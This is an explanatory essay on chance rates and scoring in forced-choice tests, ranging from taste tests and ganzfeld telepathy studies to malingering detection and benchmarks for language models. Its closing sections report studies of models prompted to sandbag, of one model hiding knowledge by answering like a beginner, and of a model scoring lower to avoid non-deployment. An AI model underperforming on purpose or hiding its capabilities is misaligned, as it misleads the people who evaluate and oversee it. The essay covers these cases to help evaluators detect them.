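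Their evidence for fainter vibrations is much weaker than it looks. They report that 536 of 932 second choices were correct, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. But the published percentages imply only 709 misses in that experiment, and adding the 223 from the earlier one gives exactly 932, so the total apparently combines both experiments. Without the earlier experiment, about 386 of 709 second choices were right, or 54%. This is 2.4 standard errors above chance, which is still some evidence that second choices carried information.

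In other tasks, second choices after a wrong answer are little better than guessing. Yellott and Curnow (1967), in *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task*, flashed a grid of 16 letters for a few thousandths of a second. Each grid contained exactly one of the letters S, T and U, and four students had to say which. After a wrong answer, they chose between the two remaining letters and were right 51% to 54% of the time. Yellott and Curnow concluded that the second choices conveyed little or no information.

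That is nearly right, though a little information probably did remain. The four students missed about 2,400 times in total, and their combined rate of 53% is almost three standard errors above 50%, but below the roughly 61% that the equal-spread model predicts. The task helps explain the difference, since a student who overlooked the one important letter could learn nothing from the other 15. Yellott and Curnow contrast this with an earlier experiment on recognizing whole words, where people could use the few letters they caught to make a better second guess.

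### Second choices in memory tests

Memory researchers likewise disagree about whether word recognition is all-or-none or graded. In 2009, Colleen Parks and Andrew Yonelinas showed people four words, one of them previously studied, and asked for a first and a second choice. Kellen and Klauer reanalysed the data in *Evaluating models of recognition memory using first- and second-choice responses* (2011). Pure signal detection models performed poorly, and the best account combined all-or-none recollection with a graded feeling of familiarity.

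*Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, by McAdoo, Key and Gronlund, describes a later test by Kellen and Klauer that needs fewer assumptions. People studied some words once and others three times, then ranked the words in sets of three or four by how likely they were to have seen each one. Kellen and Klauer looked only at sets in which people did not rank the studied word first. If an unrecognized word leaves no trace, people should rank it second equally often whether they studied it once or three times. If memory is graded, they should rank words studied three times second more often, and they did.

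Even this result didn't settle the question, because an all-or-none model with a low threshold fitted the rankings about as well. McAdoo and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the test. They showed people words one at a time and asked how confident they were that they had seen each one before. The ratings looked graded when the new words resembled the studied ones in meaning, and all-or-none when the new words were unrelated. The distractors in a multiple-choice test might likewise affect whether second answers are informative.

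Scoring second guesses separately can show whether they reflect partial knowledge or luck, which an any-match score hides. Suppose two responders each have an any-match score of 60% on 100 four-option items with two guesses per item. One gets 40 right on the first guess and 20 of the other 60 on the second, which is exactly the one in three expected by chance. The other gets 30 right on the first guess and 30 of the remaining 70, or 43%, on the second. That suggests partial knowledge, but it is only 1.7 standard errors above one in three and would need a longer test to confirm.

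### Three taste tests with the same chance rate

Food scientists use forced choice to find out whether people can taste a change in a recipe. In the *triangle test*, a taster gets three samples, two from one recipe and one from the other, and picks the odd one out. In the *three-alternative forced choice* (3-AFC), the taster gets the same set of samples but answers a more specific question, such as which one is sweetest. In the *tetrad test*, the taster gets two samples of each recipe and sorts the four into two pairs. Four samples can be paired in three ways, so the chance rate is 1/3, the same as in the other two tests.

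The tests are not equally hard. Bi and Kuesten, in *Thurstonian scaling for sensory discrimination methods*, provide code that converts the results of each test to d-prime. The table uses their examples, in which d-prime is always close to 1. The last column shows how many trials it would take to score two standard errors above chance.

| Test | Right out of 100 | Chance-corrected score | Trials needed |
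|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 42 | 0.13 | 118 |
| Tetrad | 49 | 0.24 | 36 |
| 3-AFC | 64 | 0.46 | 9 |

People can seem unable to taste a difference in the triangle test and then find it easily when asked which of the same samples is sweetest. This is known as *Gridgeman's paradox*, after the statistician N. T. Gridgeman.

This happens because the two questions call for different comparisons. Suppose two samples of the less sweet recipe happen to taste like 0 and 1.2 on a sweetness scale, and the sample of the sweeter recipe tastes like 2. A taster looking for the sweetest sample correctly picks the one at 2, but a taster looking for the odd one out wrongly picks the one at 0, because 1.2 is closer to 2 than to 0. Random variation between the two identical samples can therefore lead to a wrong answer in a triangle test even when the sweeter recipe tastes sweetest.

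Converting each score to d-prime with the formula for its own test resolves the paradox. In experiments with smells, the triangle test and 3-AFC gave almost the same d-prime. Chance correction can't do this, because it only adjusts for guessing and all three tests have the same chance rate. The tests still differ in precision after conversion. In Bi and Kuesten's examples, the standard error of d-prime is 0.17 for 3-AFC and 0.31 for the triangle test with the same number of trials.

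The triangle test is still useful when nobody knows how a new recipe differs, because 3-AFC requires the researcher to name the quality that changed. The tetrad test also works without this knowledge, and it needs less than a third as many trials as the triangle test at this d-prime, but each taster has to try four samples instead of three.

The wording of the instructions can change the task without changing the chance rate. A taster in a tetrad test might look for the two most similar samples instead of sorting all four into pairs. In two of the six possible pairs, both samples have the same recipe, so the chance rate for this strategy is also 1/3. *How task instructions affect performance on the unspecified tetrad test* used colour swatches to find out which strategy 1,857 untrained people followed. The swatches were four shades of green, A to D in order, and B and C were the most similar.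 Sorting them into pairs gives the expected answer of AB and CD, while picking the two most similar gives BC, which counts as wrong.

Two AI benchmarks with four options per question can differ in the same way. A model that scores 60% on one and 45% on the other doesn't necessarily have less knowledge of the second subject, because the second benchmark may require a harder comparison between the options.

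### D-prime for language models

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) applied the m-alternative integral to three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The test had 2,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, each with the correct answer and three distractors matched for subject and length.

| Model | Correct | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97.5% | 3.31 |
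| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.5% | 2.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 80.4% | 1.91 |

The first two scores are so high that small differences in accuracy produce large differences in d-prime. The three points between them add 0.46 to d-prime, whereas adding 0.5 in the middle of the scale takes about 15 points, from 55% to 70%. A few badly written questions could therefore change the result noticeably. Cacioli recommends using harder distractors to bring scores down to between 70% and 85%.

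The integral also assumes that the evidence for right and wrong answers has the same spread. Cacioli checked a version of this in a larger experiment with 168,000 trials, in which the models wrote their own answers. The evidence was the average log-probability a model gave to the tokens in its answer. One method estimated the spread for wrong answers at 0.52 to 0.84 times the spread for right ones. A second method should have given the same ratio if the evidence followed bell curves. But for Llama-3-8B-Base on the TriviaQA questions, the first method gave 0.78 and the second gave 1.17, which would mean that wrong answers had the larger spread.

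D-prime also depends heavily on the wrong answers. When Cacioli compared correct reference answers with randomly chosen wrong answers, d-prime was between 1.7 and 3.4. It was close to zero in most conditions when the model had written the wrong answers itself, which means the model assigned them about the same probability as the correct ones. A d-prime from a multiple-choice test therefore describes a model together with a particular set of wrong answers, and it could fall sharply if the test's writers used the model's own errors as options.

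Applying d-prime to language models also rests on a doubtful assumption about where the randomness comes from. In psychophysics, the same faint light produces different evidence each time, and d-prime measures the signal against that noise. A language model that always picks its most probable option gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the variation comes from the questions, some of which it can answer and some of which it can't.

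*Temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, is not a good substitute for sensory noise. Cacioli expected raising it to shift the criterion without affecting sensitivity, as changing the rewards for hits and false alarms does in people. Instead, measured sensitivity rose with temperature while accuracy fell. For Llama-3-8B-Base on TriviaQA, accuracy dropped from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest. A higher temperature changes both the answers and the confidence in them, so the rise in sensitivity doesn't mean the model's knowledge improved.

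D-prime can be misleading when a test mixes questions a model knows with questions it doesn't. A model that knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest scores 55%, which the integral converts to a d-prime of 1. At that d-prime, 55% of its second choices after a miss should be right, but the model would get only 33%, because it would be guessing among the three remaining options. Asking for second choices would reveal the error, as it did for the students who looked for S, T and U.

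### When a model knows but doesn't say yes

D-prime needs fewer assumptions when the aim is only to separate sensitivity from a preference for one answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether models use software tools at the right times. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). But one rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, so advice that would help one would make the other worse.

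Dong and colleagues built a test of 1,880 yes-or-no questions about whether using a tool is wise, such as running a humidifier, which helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously humid one. A fixed rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brings the room to normal. They tested 44 open models and measured how the share of yes answers changed with this score. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria on opposite sides of neutral.

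The answers depended on whether an action helped or harmed, but hardly on how much. No model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1, and a step function predicted new answers as well as a smooth curve. This pattern is closer to a threshold than to the graded evidence that signal detection theory assumes, at least on the scale these researchers chose.

Some of the models' apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". The researchers also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant using it. Of the 16 models tested this way, four were close to neutral once this preference was removed, and the other 12 were still reluctant to act. A tester could avoid the problem by replacing the yes-or-no question with a forced choice, such as describing a dry room and a wet one and asking which needs the humidifier.

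Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, reports a more extreme gap between sensitivity and the tendency to answer yes. In a pilot study, four commercial models judged whether German chat messages were written by a person or an AI. None identified more than 16% of the AI-written messages with any prompt. But the confidence ratings of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. The AUROC equals the accuracy these ratings would give in a forced choice between one message of each kind. These values correspond to a d-prime between 0.7 and 1.8, so the model could often tell the messages apart even though it seldom labeled one AI-written.

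A cautious criterion can't explain all the errors that Laubrock found. The main experiment compared six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Their answers often ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts, which gives a negative d-prime. A bias against answering "AI" would apply equally to every text and leave the ranking unchanged, so the models must have treated some of the evidence as pointing to the wrong answer. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, so the information was available, but the models didn't use it correctly in their answers.

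## Telepathy experiments and the definition of a hit

Telepathy researchers often use the same design as perception researchers, with four alternatives and one correct answer, but most psychologists doubt there is any telepathic signal to detect. The statistical case for telepathy rests on scores a few points above chance, so small choices about what counts as a hit can decide the result.

### The ganzfeld procedure

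The most debated telepathy experiment uses the *ganzfeld* (German for "total field"), a mild form of sensory isolation. *Does Psi Exist?* (Bem and Honorton, 1994) describes the usual procedure. The receiver reclines in a soundproof room under a red light, with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and white noise playing through headphones. In another room, a sender concentrates on the *target*, a picture or film clip drawn at random from a large pool. For about 30 minutes, the receiver describes aloud whatever comes to mind. The receiver then sees four pictures, the target and three decoys, and rates how well each matches those impressions.

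Utts (1991) explains in *Replication and Meta-Analysis in Parapsychology* that the chance rate depends on the random choice of the target, not on the receiver's impressions. Those impressions are not random, since some people may think of water far more often than of trains. But if each of the four pictures is equally likely to be the target, a receiver with no information will pick it 25% of the time, whatever pictures they prefer. The nonsense questions that Nowak and colleagues gave to language models had a chance rate of 25% for the same reason.

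### What a hit keeps of the ranking

The receiver's ratings rank the four pictures. A *direct hit* means the target ranked first, which happens by chance 25% of the time. A *binary hit* means it ranked first or second, which happens by chance 50% of the time, the same rate as for any two different guesses among four options. Researchers can also add up the target's ranks over all sessions, which uses the full ranking. Guessing gives an average rank of 2.5 per session, and a lower sum is better.

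These measures can disagree about the same experiment. The table shows two invented series of 40 sessions each.

| Result over 40 sessions | Expected from guessing | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target ranked first, second, third, fourth | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 16, 4, 8, 12 | 10, 18, 8, 4 |
| Direct hits | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Binary hits | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Sum of ranks | 100 | 96 | 86 |

Someone guessing at random gets 16 or more direct hits about 3% of the time, and 28 or more binary hits about 1% of the time. Series A is therefore a success when scored by direct hits but exactly at chance when scored by binary hits, and the reverse is true of series B.

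Counting only direct hits discards the most information, because a target ranked second scores the same as one ranked last. If telepathy worked like the graded evidence in signal detection theory, researchers could detect it more easily by using the full ranking. Psi Encyclopedia's *Free-Response Methods* calls that assumption debatable, since nobody knows how telepathy would work. Theory is therefore little help in choosing a measure.

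### When any of several measures may count

In 1985 the psychologist Ray Hyman published a critique of 42 ganzfeld studies. Many had used more than one measure of success without adjusting their tests for it. Researchers normally call a result significant if luck would produce one at least as good less than 5% of the time. If they can choose among several measures, they are more likely to get a significant result by luck. According to Utts, Hyman simulated studies that counted as successes if any of four measures was significant, and guessing succeeded 22% of the time.

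How fast the error rate grows depends on how closely the measures agree. The table gives the probability that at least one measure is significant by chance when each alone has an error rate of exactly 5%. The middle column assumes that the scores follow bell curves and that every pair of measures has a correlation of 0.8.

| Measures tried | Always agree | Correlation of 0.8 | Independent | Never significant together |
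|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 10.6% | 18.5% | 20% |

The last column is the upper limit, so four tests with true error rates of 5% cannot reach Hyman's 22%, and some of the simulated tests must have had error rates above 5%. The ganzfeld measures also overlap heavily. In *A Joint Communiqué*, Hyman and Honorton (1986) report a correlation of 0.61 between direct and binary hits and about 0.8 or more between the other pairs. This overlap suggests an error rate of around 11%, which is half of Hyman's figure but still twice the nominal 5%.

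In small studies the inflation can be milder, because hits come in whole numbers and a guesser's chance of reaching significance on each measure is usually below 5%. With 20 sessions, a result is significant if it has at least nine direct hits (which a guesser gets 4.1% of the time), at least 15 binary hits (2.1%) or a rank sum of at most 41 (4.4%). Hyman and Honorton give 3.6% for the rank sum, which matches a rougher approximation. A guesser meets at least one of the three criteria 6.7% of the time.

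Researchers can use two measures honestly if they make the threshold for each stricter. Honorton calculated that a 20-session study could count either ten direct hits or a rank sum of 40 as a success. Using both measures would then require only one more direct hit than using direct hits alone.

Hyman argued that the researchers had other choices, such as whether to analyse conditions separately and when to stop collecting data. He suspected that the real error rate was close to 31%, the share of successes he found after splitting the 42 studies into 80 smaller ones.

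### Honorton's single measure

Charles Honorton, a parapsychologist who had run several of the studies, agreed that multiple measures were a problem. He first divided the 5% threshold by the number of measures in each study, which lowered the share of significant studies from 55% to 45%. He then applied one measure, direct hits, to the 28 studies that reported enough information. Twelve of the 28 (43%) were significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. The combined result was 6.6 standard errors above chance.

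Honorton picked this measure after the results were in, but it was the obvious choice because the first published ganzfeld study had used it and more studies reported it than any other measure. Researchers may still have left direct hits out of their reports when there were few. Bem and Honorton therefore added ten studies that did not report hit rates and assumed that each had scored exactly at chance. The combined result fell to 5.67 standard errors above chance. It would have been non-significant only if those ten studies had averaged about 2.5 standard errors below chance.

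Some of the 28 studies used five or six candidate pictures instead of four. To compare them, Bem and Honorton convert a hit rate P among k candidates to the equivalent for two candidates:

π = P(k − 1)/(1 + P(k − 2)).

The average π was 0.62, which corresponds to a hit rate of 35% with four candidates. The formula for π assumes that the odds of preferring the target to any one decoy stay the same when the number of decoys changes. The chance-corrected score assumes instead that the share of known answers stays the same, so it would convert 35% with four candidates to 57% with two.

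Hyman accepted much of this, and in a joint statement he and Honorton agreed that neither selective reporting nor multiple analysis could reasonably explain the overall result. They still disagreed about whether it was evidence of telepathy, because fixing the measure does not correct flaws in the experiments. In some early studies, for example, the receiver judged the same physical picture that the sender had handled, which might have carried fingerprints or smudges.

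Hyman had tried to estimate the effect of such flaws. He predicted that a study without three of them would have a hit rate of 27%, close to chance. The psychometrician David Saunders objected that nine flaws can form 84 groups of three, and that Hyman had picked the group most strongly related to the results, which was a version of the mistake Hyman criticized.

In *Parapsychology*, a report written for the US National Research Council in the 1980s, Harris and Rosenthal (2024) estimate that the true hit rate was about one in three after allowing for flaws and unpublished studies. In their *Postscript*, they found no significant relationship between Hyman's own ratings of six flaws and the results. This is only weak reassurance, because with 28 studies a real influence of moderate size could easily go unnoticed. The ratings accounted for 19% of the variation in effect size, while six random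 variables would account for about 22% on average.

A true hit rate of one in three also fits the number of significant studies poorly. Utts calculates that at that rate, a study with 28 sessions, the median size, would be significant only 18% of the time. About five of the 28 studies should then have been significant, but 12 were. At a true rate of 38%, the average on the scale that Harris and Rosenthal use, about ten would be expected. Either the effect was larger than their cautious estimate of one in three, or flaws and selection contributed some of the significant results.

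### Displacement in card guessing

Earlier telepathy researchers widened the definition of a hit in a different way. In the card-guessing experiments that J. B. Rhine began at Duke University in 1930, people tried to name the order of 25 cards, five each of five symbols. A guesser averages five hits by chance. Some researchers also looked for *displacement*, in which a call matches the card before or after the intended one. Schmeidler, in *Studying Individual Psi Experiences*, describes displacement as telepathic information that is partly right and partly wrong, which would be a good reason to measure it.

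The baseline depends on how the researcher uses the extra cards. If the plan is to compare every call with the next card only, there are 24 comparisons, because the last call has no next card. The guesser then averages 4.8 matches. If a call counts when it matches the card before, the intended card or the card after, the chance rate for most calls is

1 − (20 × 19 × 18)/(25 × 24 × 23) = 50.4%.

The fraction is the probability that three cards from the deck all show other symbols. The first and last calls have only two cards to match, so their chance rate is 36.7%. Under this any-match rule, a guesser averages 12.3 hits in 25 calls, which would look like strong evidence of telepathy to anyone who still expected an average of five.

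A researcher could instead score the three positions separately and report the best one. Each score would have the right chance rate, but the probability of at least one significant result would be about 14%. That is higher than the rate for four ganzfeld measures with a correlation of 0.8, because a match with the next card is almost independent of a match with the intended one.

Also, the spread of chance scores depends on how the guesser calls the cards. A guesser who calls "star" 25 times always gets five ordinary hits. One who calls each symbol five times has a standard deviation of 2.04 hits, slightly more than the 2.00 for independent trials. The psychologist Chester Kellogg criticised Rhine's statistics on this point, but the correction made little difference. Under the any-match rule, the problem is larger because a guesser who repeats a symbol can score hits on three neighbouring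 calls from a single card.

The simplest remedy is to use the same rule to score the same calls against shuffled decks or the deck from another run. Hyman recommends a similar check for ganzfeld studies, comparing each receiver's first choice with the target from a different session. This is like shuffling a benchmark's answer key. But it cannot catch every problem. For example, if guessers see each card after calling it, they can match the previous card 24 times out of 24 by repeating what they saw.

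In *Anomaly or Artifact?* (1994), Hyman complains more broadly that parapsychologists present displacement and similar effects as characteristics of telepathy when they appear in the data, but accept any other significant result when these effects are absent. A hypothesis that can succeed in so many ways is much more likely to succeed by chance than any one of its tests.

### Uneven target frequencies

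Between 1983 and 1989, Honorton's laboratory ran a new series of ganzfeld experiments in which a computer chose the targets and recorded the ratings. Bem and Honorton report 106 direct hits in 329 sessions, or 32%. A guesser would do that well about twice in a thousand tries. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 27% to 37%. (Their paper prints 30% to 35%, which does not match the interval it gives for π.)

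They left out another 25 sessions that all used the same four film clips. Receivers got 16 hits (64%) in those sessions, but a preference for particular clips could have inflated the score. If the clip they favoured was also the most frequent target, they would beat 25% without any telepathy, as would a language model on four-option questions if the letter it picks most often is also the most common correct answer. Even a perfect random generator can produce uneven target frequencies in a short experiment.

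Hyman called the new experiments a praiseworthy improvement but thought that Honorton's team had not tested the randomization well enough. In the main data, he found a hit rate of 27% for targets that occurred once or twice and 36% for those that occurred three or more times. A trend that strong would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. Receivers scored close to chance the first time a clip served as the target, and nearly all the hits above chance came from repeat appearances.

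In his reply to Hyman, Bem calculated a separate baseline for each set of clips from how often receivers chose each clip and how often it was the target. Allowing for these preferences lowered the average hit rate only from 31.5% to 30.7%. Receivers chose a clip 29% of the time when it was the target and 22% of the time when it was a decoy. The order of the clips could not explain the excess either. Receivers favoured the first and last clips, but the target was most often third, so the expected hit rate was 24.7%.

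Bem's analysis is good evidence that uneven frequencies did not produce the result. It doesn't explain the pattern Hyman found, but Bem points out that Hyman found it by searching the data without a specific hypothesis. Repeat appearances of a clip also necessarily came in later sessions, which had more experienced experimenters and more receivers selected for earlier success. When Hyman checked sets in which every clip had been a target, the hit rate for first appearances was 27.5%, with a confidence interval from 17% to 40%. That interval is compatible with both guessing and the effect that Bem and Honorton reported.

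### Attempts to repeat the result

Both sides had agreed that other laboratories would have to settle the matter. In another article called *Does Psi Exist?*, Milton and Wiseman (1999) combined 30 studies from seven laboratories, with 1,198 sessions, all begun after Hyman and Honorton had published their standards. When a study had several main measures, they averaged the results instead of picking the best one. The combined result was 0.70 standard errors above chance, and a result at least that high would occur by chance 24% of the time.

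Their method gives a study with four sessions as much weight as one with 100. Weighting the published results by the number of sessions raises the total to 0.94 standard errors, which chance could still easily produce. Together, the studies were large enough to detect a moderate effect. If they had all counted direct hits and the true hit rate had been 32%, the total should have been between five and six standard errors above chance.

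Milton and Wiseman consider whether the new experiments lacked conditions that help telepathy. The experiments used film clips nearly as often as Honorton's laboratory had, but in most cases the experimenters did not report how outgoing the receivers were or how strongly the receivers believed in telepathy. A proponent can therefore still blame the conditions. That explanation would be more convincing if someone named the necessary conditions in advance and then obtained the effect.

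They also describe a possible leak in Honorton's experiments. In about 80% of the sessions with film clips, a very faint trace of the soundtrack reached the receiver's headphones. They do not think that this or any other known leak clearly explains the results. But the leak shows why it is hard to infer a cause from a hit rate above chance. Telepathy, a faint soundtrack and a flawed random generator could all produce a hit rate of 32%, just as a language model can score above 25% through knowledge or through clues in the options.

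In a 2010 meta-analysis, Storm, Tressoldi and Di Risio described the ganzfeld as one of parapsychology's most consistent and reliable methods. After Hyman criticized them, they conceded that the evidence is largely statistical but maintained that receivers identify hidden targets instead of guessing them.

In *Optimising methodological practices within psychology*, Pooley (2024) compares the ganzfeld meta-analyses and shows that their results depend on which studies the reviewers included. Choosing among sets of studies raises the same problem as choosing among measures. Pooley analyses data from a preregistered ganzfeld experiment using a *specification curve*, which reports the results of many reasonable analyses instead of one selected analysis. A programmer from outside the research team tested that experiment's software, because preregistering the definition of a hit does not prevent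 a program from leaking the target.

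## What a score below chance shows

A score well below chance is unlikely to come from guessing. Someone who guesses on 100 two-option questions will usually get between 40 and 60 right. Someone who gets only 10 right probably had some way of telling right answers from wrong ones, because reversing every answer would give a score of 90. Psychologists use this reasoning to detect people who pretend to have lost their memory, sight or hearing. AI researchers have begun to use it to check whether models give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly.

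Avoiding the right answer takes as much knowledge as choosing it when there are two options, but less when there are four. On a four-option test, a responder who can recognize only one wrong option on each item scores 33% on average by ruling it out and guessing, or 0% by choosing it every time. So a score of 0% on such a test is strong evidence of some knowledge, but it doesn't mean the responder could have scored 100%.

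### Tests for feigned impairment

In a typical test, the examinee chooses between a right and a wrong answer on every trial and has to guess if unsure. A person with no memory of the material should score about 50%, while a person pretending not to remember it may avoid the right answers and score lower. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) describes scores below chance as the best indicator of malingering (faking or exaggerating an illness).

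In the Test of Memory Malingering, the examinee looks at 50 line drawings and then picks each one out from a pair. *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* describes a patient who got 26, 15 and 23 right in three rounds. A guesser would score 15 or lower in one round about 0.3% of the time, and at least once in three rounds about 1% of the time. The 15 is therefore unlikely to be luck, although the other two scores look like guessing.

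Examiners may suspect malingering even when a score is above chance. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, a score of 45 or less in a later round is reason enough for suspicion. This cutoff relies on people with real impairments usually doing well, because the test is much easier than it looks. Researchers have to test patients to check this, whereas they can show that guessers average 25 by arithmetic alone.

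In laboratory studies, checking for below-chance scores detects 40% to 60% of people who feign and clears about 95% of genuine cases, according to *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019). At those rates, many accusations would be false if feigning were uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 examinees were feigning, the test would flag about 50 of them and about 45 of the 900 genuine cases. An examiner can reduce false accusations by flagging only scores so low that a guesser would almost never get them.

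Many people who feign escape detection because they anticipate the test. Orthey and colleagues report that about 40% of them choose wrong answers, while 45% to 50% mix right and wrong answers to look like they are guessing. In their own experiment, they asked students to feign red-green colour blindness and warned them that tests would follow. Of the 79 who followed the instructions, 73 said they had mixed their answers.

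But people are poor at imitating chance. They switch between right and wrong answers about 60% of the time, while a guesser switches 50% of the time. On a 100-trial test, counting the switches separated the students from simulated guessers with an AUROC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Orthey and colleagues also made the colours stronger on some trials than on others, which would make no difference to someone who couldn't tell them apart. Accuracy changed with colour strength for 28% of the students who took this version, compared with 5% of simulated guessers.

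Cacioli (2026) points out in *Below-Chance Blindness* that below-chance scores are rare outside the laboratory, even among people who feign. In *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) compared three tests taken by 1,032 people in forensic cases. Sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores, and several tests together produced more of them than a single test did. But counting a below-chance score on any of the tests is an any-match rule, so false alarms add up across tests, as they did across measures in the telepathy studies.

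### How the chance rate affects the detection of deliberate failure

Suppose a responder knows every answer and always avoids the right one. If the chance rate is c, a guesser would miss n items in a row with probability

(1 − c)^n.

The table shows how many misses in a row it takes to bring this probability below 5%.

| Set-up | Chance rate | Misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Three different guesses at a four-option item | 75% | 3 |
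| One guess at a two-option item, or two at a four-option item | 50% | 5 |
| One guess at a four-option item | 25% | 11 |
| One guess at a ten-option item | 10% | 29 |
| One guess at a 100-option item | 1% | 299 |

Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, apply this to hearing tests in which the listener picks each word from a list. If the list has seven words or fewer, a guesser would get all the words in a 20-word test wrong less than 5% of the time, so guessing is an unlikely explanation for a score of zero. With eight or more words on the list, a guesser would score zero more than 5% of the time.

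Most responders who fail on purpose will not know every answer. Suppose one knows a share p of the answers, deliberately misses those and guesses the rest. It scores (1 − p)c, which is pc below chance. For this gap to be z times a guesser's standard error, the test needs

n = (z²/p²) × (1 − c)/c

trials. The formula for detecting knowledge in an honest responder has c/(1 − c) in place of (1 − c)/c. A high chance rate therefore makes deliberate failure easier to detect and knowledge harder to detect. If p is 10%, a gap of two standard errors below chance takes 1,200 trials at a chance rate of 25%, 400 at 50% and 133 at 75%.

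Partial knowledge can reverse this advantage, as it did for honest responders. A responder who knows only one distractor per four-option item can miss every item by choosing that distractor, and 12 trials are enough to put it two standard errors below chance. If it has to name two options, it must guess the second from the remaining three and will be right a third of the time. It then scores 33% against a chance rate of 50%, and it takes 36 trials to fall two standard errors below chance.

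### Language models told to do badly

Cacioli tested the below-chance method on three small language models, using ten-option questions, where chance is 10%. The models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects after being told to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. All 12 scores were above chance, and the lowest was 15.6%. Two of the models gave mostly the same answers as they had without the instruction.

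Those two models could avoid right answers when given a more specific instruction. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 2.4% in economics and Phi-3.5-mini scored 3.0%. The third model, Llama-3-8B, did not fall below chance even with this instruction. A model told to do badly therefore won't necessarily avoid the right answers, even if it can.

Llama-3-8B had instead responded to the first instruction by favouring certain letters. In a second experiment, reported in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) rotated the options, and the model still chose E about half the time. It scored 72% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. A tester who used only questions with the answer at A would have seen a score well below 10% and might have inferred that the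 model was avoiding the right answers.

In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 250 four-option questions and told each model roughly what percentage to answer correctly.

| Percentage requested | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
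| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not reported |

Gan and colleagues compare these scores with 23.7% rather than 25% because the letters were not equally common in the answer key. A model that ignores the questions has an expected score equal to the sum, over all letters, of each letter's share of the key times its share of the model's answers. This sum can't be lower than the rarest letter's share of the key, which was 23.7% here. Claude's 22.4% is slightly below that, but luck could easily explain the difference. Gemini's 12.8% is four standard errors below it, and a score of 1.2% is only three right answers out of 250. Models with scores this low must have used information about the right answers to avoid them.

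The scores don't show a motive, since the models were following an instruction. A model can also hide its knowledge without scoring below chance. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer like a beginner, it scored 32%, compared with 97% normally, and its answers were spread across all four letters. Someone who saw only the 32% would probably conclude that the model knew little.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model scored lower when it learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. On a four-option test, a model could stay below that threshold with a score of 49%, which is far above the 25% expected by chance.

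### Innocent causes

A low score can also come from the questions, the answer key or the scoring code. For example, if a false answer is a popular misconception, people and models that have learned it will score below chance without deliberately answering wrong. In a test of memory for a crime, an innocent person might score below 50% because the false details sound more plausible. A tester can measure the score that guessing produces by giving the questions to people who know nothing about the crime.

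An incorrect answer key can make a model score below chance even when it knows the answers. If a program numbers the options from zero but the key numbers them from one, a model that knows every answer will score 0%. As with misleading options, the low score reflects real information, but nobody intended to hide that information. If the tester reads the model's "wrong" answers and finds that a few are right, the key needs checking.

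A model can also score below chance without any information about the answers. A model that always chooses A will score 10% if A is the right answer on only 10% of the questions. Shuffling the options removes this effect on average. Refusals and answers that the scoring program can't read also lower the score if they count as wrong. If a guesser refuses 40% of four-option questions, its expected score falls from 25% to 15%. On 100 questions, that is more than two standard errors below chance, although the model is still right on 25% of the questions it answers. Testers should therefore report refusals and unreadable answers separately.

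Steffens and colleagues list misunderstandings and equipment faults as possible causes of below-chance scores in hearing tests. They also describe a very tired child who scored below the range expected from guessing on a test of which loudspeaker a sound came from. Fatigue alone should lead to guessing, so the child may have been unwilling to cooperate, misunderstood the task or just been unlucky.

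### Unlearned models

In unlearning evaluations, a tester who treats lower accuracy as better may reward a model for avoiding right answers it can still recognize. Suppose an unlearned model scores 10% on a long four-option test, well below the 25% expected from guessing. If it answered every question and the tester has ruled out position bias, its answers still contain information about the right ones. Someone who crossed out the model's choice and guessed among the other three options would score about 30%.

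A model could also score 10% by often answering "I don't know". Suppose the tester adds that option, and the model picks it on 60% of the questions and guesses among the original four on the rest. The model is then right on 25% of the questions it answers, or 10% of the total, and crossing out its choices gives no advantage over random guessing.

A model without the knowledge would score 25% by guessing, but that score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A model could also get 25% by always choosing the same letter, or by mixing right and wrong answers as the students who feigned colour blindness did. The tester needs other evidence, such as the model's answers to questions without options.

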